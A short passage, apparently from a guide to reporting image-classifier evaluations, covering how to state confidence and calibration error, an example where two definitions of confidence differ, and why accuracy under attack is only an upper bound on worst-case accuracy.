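| Confidence | Highest class probability, calibration error 1 point on clean photographs and 4 on noisy ones | Whether the network notices the damage |

The report should name the number it uses as confidence, because products define it differently. In one example from Delaunay, a model gave its top answer a probability of 0.896 but returned a "confidence" of 0.632, calculated from how spread out all the probabilities were. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more failures. If nobody searched for input changes that cause failures, the entry for accuracy under attack should read "not tested".
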